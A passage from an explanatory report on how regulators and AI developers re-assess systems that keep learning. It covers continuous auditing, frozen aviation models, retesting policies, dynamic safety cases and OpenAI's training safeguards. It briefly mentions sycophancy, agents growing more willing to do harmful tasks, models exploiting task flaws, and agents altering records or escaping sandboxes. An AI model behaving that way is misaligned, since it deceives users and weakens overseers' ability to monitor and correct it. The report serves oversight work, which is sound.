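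These interviews are useful evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how often certificates become wrong. Most participants worked in Europe, only four were assessors, and the interviews ended in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little from them about agents that write their own notes. Brecker and colleagues also expect learning to make assessment results more reliable in most cases, because learning is meant to improve performance. That seems too optimistic about safety, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested became more willing to carry out harmful tasks after learning from harmless ones.

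### Continuous auditing

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a method for the kind of repeated assessment that Brecker and colleagues want. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the specification, ETSI TS 104 008, which works roughly like this:

1. The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
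2. It turns them into risks, measurements and thresholds that software can check.
3. A trigger starts an assessment cycle. This could be a scheduled date, a model update, a change in the data or an unusual drop in performance.
4. Software gathers evidence, such as logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. The result updates the system's conformity status. If the provider then fixes a problem, the next cycle checks whether the fix worked.

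The provider can judge the results itself or give outside auditors access to the evidence. A certification body can also use the evidence, so that a certificate depends on recent measurements instead of a years-old review. Each system has named people responsible for managing its risks.

For CodeBot, a requirement not to help criminals might become a threshold of refusing at least 98% of exploit requests, with a new audit cycle after every 100 notes. If refusals fell to 95% in June, CodeBot would lose its conforming status. The person responsible might delete the notes about approved exploit work, and the next cycle would show whether refusals had recovered. But until the June cycle ran, CodeBot could have been helping criminals while it still had conforming status. Like other monitoring, continuous auditing can therefore detect a problem only after it has begun, unless the provider also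 uses it as an update gate that tests changes before they take effect.

Measuring more often also doesn't help if nobody measures the right thing. OpenAI could have rerun its release evaluations of GPT-4o every hour without detecting the sycophancy, because none of them measured it. Running a cycle after every Composer update would mean about 1,750 cycles a year, so human auditors could examine only a small sample of the evidence and would mostly have to rely on the thresholds.

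### Why aviation still freezes its models

Civil aviation has been much more cautious. A 2015 NASA report on certifying adaptive systems, by engineers at Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, explains that certification assumes engineers can completely specify an aircraft system's correct behaviour and verify it before the system operates. An adaptive controller doesn't fit this assumption well, even if its program code never changes, because the numbers the code uses change during flight.

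If a controller adjusts ten gains and each can take 100 values, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations. Engineers could test every line of the code and still try almost none of them. A stability proof can cover all the combinations, but only if the aircraft behaves as the proof assumes, which the machine in the example by Rohrs and his colleagues did not do.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them, so it does not address whether a system that learns in operation can be shown to be stable. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

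Freezing a controller during flight usually does little harm, because most improvements can wait until the aircraft has landed. The main exception is in-flight damage. A frozen controller has only the responses its designers planned, so one that adapts to a broken control surface might save the aircraft. Runtime assurance might allow some adaptation. Since 2017 the standards organisation ASTM has had a practice for using it to keep complex functions on unmanned aircraft within safe bounds.

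### What makes AI developers test again

Few authorities approve general-purpose AI models before release, so developers' own policies largely determine when they retest their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that developers typically plan evaluations during training and both before and after release.

Early policies scheduled tests according to how much a model had been trained. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least with every doubling of effective training compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better training methods. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had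 accumulated.

A rule that uses training compute to decide when a model needs new tests works reasonably well when developers improve models mainly through larger training runs. But it would never require a new test of a CodeBot that learns only by writing notes and tools, because that takes no training compute. Such changes can still matter a lot, as GPT-5.4-nano's results on spreadsheet tasks showed.

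OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework also calls for new assessments when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the old reports inapplicable, or when a small update increases capabilities unexpectedly. The second rule is a bit circular, since someone has to test the update to discover the increase.

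The European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is broader. Developers that sign it agree to update their safety reports when a model's capabilities, propensities or tools change materially, or after a serious incident. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. At Composer's pace, a model could be updated 870 times between two reports, so the code's effectiveness depends heavily on developers noticing which updates are material.

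Developers sometimes learn that they need a new test only when the old ones miss something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use, in ways that the evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Starting with a small group made it much safer to learn from these failures. The same approach would be harder for a product with thousands of copies that learn separately, because each might fail differently.

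OpenAI has since proposed that developers also agree on shared capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses one of these limits. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It probably also wouldn't capture most of what an agent gains from better notes and tools.

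### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is meant to explain why a system is safe enough to use, which a test result doesn't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing AI systems, including training and fine-tuning, and about releasing them.

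A safety case can become outdated, just as a test can. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safety cases for AI, borrowing methods used for self-driving cars. Developers would link claims in the safety case to measurements, and software would flag a claim when its measurement crosses a limit.

Suppose the developer argues that CodeBot gives criminals no significant help, and supports this with three claims: CodeBot refuses at least 98% of exploit requests, the company suspends suspicious accounts within a day, and CodeBot has no access to customers' passwords. If the refusal rate falls to 95% in June, the software flags the first claim and the conclusion that depends on it. The evidence about passwords is unaffected because it concerns the network, not CodeBot's behaviour, so nobody has to gather it again.

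The developer can now repair CodeBot or revise the argument. It might argue, for example, that 95% is good enough because suspensions have become faster. But a developer under commercial pressure could make a similar excuse at 92% and again at 89%, which would be bio-creep in the argument instead of the software. Outside reviewers would be more likely to notice this if they could see every earlier version of the safety case.

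In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended this approach to systems still in training. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for a frontier model (one of the most capable models). This makes sense because an agent in training is already acting, and every training step changes it. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

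The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals for developers to avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, keep records that agents can't alter, and monitor training closely enough to pause a run before it does harm. Developers would also use versions of the model from the same run to search for weaknesses in the sandbox. This partly addresses the risk that a limit will hold against today's version but fail against a more capable one, but the sandbox still has to contain the version attacking it.

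According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's September guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. These rules are stricter than a promise to consider the evidence, but the managers all work for the company that wants to build the model. The guidelines cover only training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes safeguards for later stages, such as alignment tests and close monitoring when employees start using a model.

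### A version, a procedure or a set of limits

The regimes differ in what they approve or assess, and in what happens when the system changes:

| Regime | What it covers | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA without a plan | A version | A significant change needs a new application |
| FDA with a plan | A version and a procedure for listed changes | A listed change that passes its tests needs no new application |
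| EU AI Act | A version and changes described in advance | An unplanned change needs a new assessment if it affects compliance or purpose |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | The latest results of a repeated procedure | The next cycle updates the system's status |
| European aviation guidance | A frozen version | Learning in operation is outside its scope |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The continuation of a training run, under limits and monitoring | An unanswered urgent alert pauses the run |

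The FDA and the EU both let a system learn after approval if its provider can describe the learning well enough beforehand. Describing the learning is much easier for the X-ray program than for CodeBot. The X-ray program has one task, and doctors can usually find out whether a lung had really collapsed. CodeBot has thousands of tasks, and a flaw in the code it writes may stay hidden for years.

None of these regimes relies on limits alone, though limits would be an obvious alternative for a system like CodeBot. This is partly because regulators often have to decide both whether a product works and whether it can cause a particular kind of harm. A hospital could prevent the X-ray program from changing records or contacting patients, and those limits would hold through every update, but the program could still report a collapsed lung to a doctor as healthy.
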